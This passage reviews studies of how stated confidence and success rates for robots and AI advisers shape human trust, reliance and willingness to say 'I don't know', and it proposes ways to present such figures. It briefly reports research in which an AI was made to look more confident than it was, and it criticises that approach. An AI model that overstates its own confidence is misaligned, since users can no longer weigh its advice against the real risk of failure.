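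*What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compared four kinds of feedback (sparse or rich, visual or audio) on a robot that shares control with its user. In a sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52, and the other three kinds had no significant effect. In a shelving task, sparse visual feedback raised trust from 4.40 to 5.28, but this increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two increases, 0.96 and 0.88, are nearly the same, so the results are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the benefit depends on the task. The ratings also don't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments.

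A larger experiment tested whether people can use a stated success rate. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, analysed the answers of 101 people who judged robots on 16 household-style tasks. Before each video, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none:

- the robot's estimated success rate on the task
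- its most likely way of failing
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a past failure on a similar task.

The "estimates" were success rates measured in published tests. The software picked a video of a success or a failure at random, with the chance of a success equal to the measured rate. The displayed rate was therefore about as accurate as such a number can be.

People were more comfortable with a robot, and trusted it more, when the estimated success rate they saw was higher. Before each video, the researchers asked whether people felt confident that the robot would succeed, and counted agreement as a prediction of success. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved these predictions, which were right 61.9% of the time when it was shown.

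That is less impressive than it looks, because someone who predicted success every time would have been right about 66% of the time, the average success rate. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure, even though a person who sees "60%" and answers "neutral" has understood the number quite well. The experiment shows that people take a stated success rate into account, but not that they make better decisions with it.

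### People follow the label even when it is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues deliberately gave people misleading confidence labels. The 184 participants attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to get 10 of the 20 right. In an earlier pilot, people working alone were right about 26% of the time.

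On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The advice raised accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 18 to 23. On seven puzzles, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, with an interval of 0 to 4. The other five had medium labels.

The table shows how people responded to each label. The two middle columns are odds ratios, where 1 means the harmful response was as common as the helpful one.

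| AI's stated confidence | Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | Rated usefulness, four-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

High confidence in a wrong answer misled some people, but most who had started with the right answer kept it. Low confidence in a right answer had a stronger effect, because most people who had started with a wrong answer ignored the correction. A designer who understates a robot's confidence out of caution can therefore cause errors too.

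Fregosi and colleagues call the labels on the eight puzzles "calibrated" and those on the seven "miscalibrated", but calibration is a property of many answers together. When a perfectly calibrated AI reports 90% confidence, it is wrong one time in ten, and this experiment would count each of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. The researchers varied something closer to discrimination. The 18-point gap shows how strongly people follow a label, but it doesn't predict how much a team would gain from recalibrating its AI.

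Over the whole session, the high and low labels were right eight times and wrong seven times, hardly better than chance. Nobody told the participants this, and they barely noticed. They rated the usefulness of the advice at 2.21 when the label was right and 2.09 when it was wrong. Their ratings differed five times as much between high and low labels. Users' satisfaction with a confidence display is therefore poor evidence that the display is accurate.

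Fregosi and colleagues also describe earlier studies of AI advice. In a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people were more willing to follow the AI when it stated more than 80% confidence and more sceptical when it stated less than 60%. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that making an AI look more confident than it was could sometimes improve people's decisions, because people don't use probabilities perfectly. That may work in a simple task where the AI is usually better than the person. But the displayed number then no longer estimates how often the AI is right, so people can't compare it with a threshold based on the consequences of failure.

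### What people infer without a display

People form an impression of a robot's confidence even when the robot doesn't display it. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched agents choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident each agent seemed. Some agents were presented as people and others as robots, but the same statistical model generated the behaviour of both.

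In the main analysis of 113 people, faster choices seemed more confident. Right choices got an average confidence rating of 55 and wrong ones 45. The robot got 54 and the person 46, although they performed equally well. This gap between robot and person remained when the researchers replaced the picture of a robot with the words "computer algorithm" (57 against 48), shrank in a general-knowledge quiz (63 against 59), and disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

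This affected reliance too. In a further experiment, 52 people made a choice, saw advice, and could then change their minds. When the advice contradicted their choice, the odds that they switched were about four times as high if it supposedly came from an algorithm rather than a person.

The last experiment tested whether an algorithm's early accuracy affects how confident it seems. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but the one with the better start still seemed more confident, at 59 against 55. The difference is small, but it suggests that a supplier's demonstration on easy parts could affect how confident people think the robot is on difficult ones.

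Speed can also have the opposite effect. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* describes research in which short delays made a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better*, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated the AI higher than those who waited 2 seconds, even when the answers were identical, though they didn't use it any differently. People may see speed as a sign of confidence when a robot chooses between two pictures, but as carelessness when it answers an open question. Either interpretation can mislead a robot's user, because a pause may come from a slow network connection rather than a difficult decision. The user can at least check an explicit number against outcomes.

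### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

An operator who is unsure can often stop the robot or ask a colleague. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to hold back like this. Their preprint reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI they used almost always got wrong.

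In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a replication with 310 people, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it. The second study also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, their average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

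The other three studies, with 812, 843 and 853 people, paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. Declining cost nothing. In study 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined: without AI, with AI | Right: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
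| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

Money made people somewhat more careful. In study 2, they asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. But those with AI still answered 98% of the questions and got only 17% right, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average. Those without AI lost about 1 cent, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

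Because of the choice of questions, the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% doesn't show that AI advice generally makes people less accurate. If the AI had usually been right, following it just as readily would have made people more accurate. Declining less often would also have made sense, because good advice is a reason to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

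People with AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so bad advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the logic-puzzle experiment, most people resisted wrong advice when their own first answer was right. Writing down an answer before seeing the advice may have helped them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

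These experiments also did not vary a confidence display, so, as IBM Think points out, they do not show whether an uncertainty label would have made people more cautious.

### Percentages, frequencies, words, intervals or alerts

The experiments above don't establish which format works best. Sheidlower and colleagues showed the success rate as a frequency and a percentage together, as in "1/5 times, or 20% of the time", so their results can't separate the effects of the two. A frequency does have the advantage that it can show how many cases it is based on. "4 of 5" and "80 of 100" are both 80%, but by the Wilson formula the first is compatible with a true success rate of 38% to 96% and the second with 71% to 87%. This works only if the figures are real counts. "Right in 82 of 100 such cases" is misleading if it only restates a network's raw 82%.

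Fregosi and colleagues used words because people interpret the same percentage differently. They point out that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. But they didn't test words against numbers, and words are ambiguous too, since one designer's "high" may start at 75% and another's at 95%. If a grasp is worth attempting only above 95%, a label that covers both 82% and 96% doesn't show whether to attempt it. A display can avoid this by putting the word beside the number, or by using words for actions, such as "go ahead" and "check first", with the threshold set in advance.

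None of these experiments showed participants an interval. Fregosi and colleagues cite research in which confidence intervals, like percentages and words, affected whether people followed a system's recommendations, but that doesn't show that intervals improve decisions. An interval is still the natural choice for a position estimate, since a driver can use "within 10 cm, 95% of the time" to judge how much room to leave. For a single grasp, which either succeeds or fails, an interval such as "73% to 88%" describes uncertainty about the success rate, but a user could easily misread it as a range of possible results.

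Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This follows from the extra workload in Desai and colleagues' experiment, but the results she lists compare feedback with no feedback. They don't test feedback given only during failures.

An alert also depends on how well the robot's confidence separates failures from successes. The arm that stated 95%, 75% or 55% before each of 200 grasps failed 52 times. An alert below 70% would go off for 40 grasps and catch 16 of the failures. The other 36 failures would be more than a fifth of the 160 grasps without an alert. With the limit at 80%, the alert would go off for half of all grasps and still miss 18 failures. In both cases, an operator who took silence to mean "safe" would be badly misled. A workshop that uses alerts to reduce the workload should tell its operators how often the robot fails without one.

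### What to state beside the number

A percentage alone leaves out most of what a user needs in order to judge it. For the arm, a fuller display might read:

> The gripper has an 82% chance of holding this part for five seconds. In tests, it held 82 of 100 parts with this rating. The tests used dry metal parts in daylight, with the current gripper and software.

The first sentence names the event and the time span. The second gives the record, so the user can see that the number comes from 100 real grasps. The third gives the conditions, so someone with a tray of oily parts knows the 82% may not apply. If the software can detect that the parts or the lighting have changed, it should replace the percentage with "no record for these conditions".

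In Sheidlower and colleagues' study of the four kinds of information, 84% of participants found the success rate on a similar task useful, and 79% found the robot's estimate for the task at hand useful. Nineteen participants wrote that the usefulness of past results depended on how similar the tasks were. Similarity is hard for software to judge. The researchers tried language models and numerical comparisons of the task descriptions, but got the most consistent results when three people watched the videos and matched the tasks by hand. A display that uses results from a similar task should therefore name that task and let the user decide whether it is similar enough.

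Descriptions of failures were also called useful by 63% to 71% of participants, although they didn't significantly improve people's predictions. They may still help people prevent damage, because someone who knows that the robot tends to drop things can put a hand under the vase. In a smaller study in a university lobby, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf. One wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another worried about a can landing on a tile floor. A success rate doesn't address those concerns, so the display should also show what usually happens when the robot fails.
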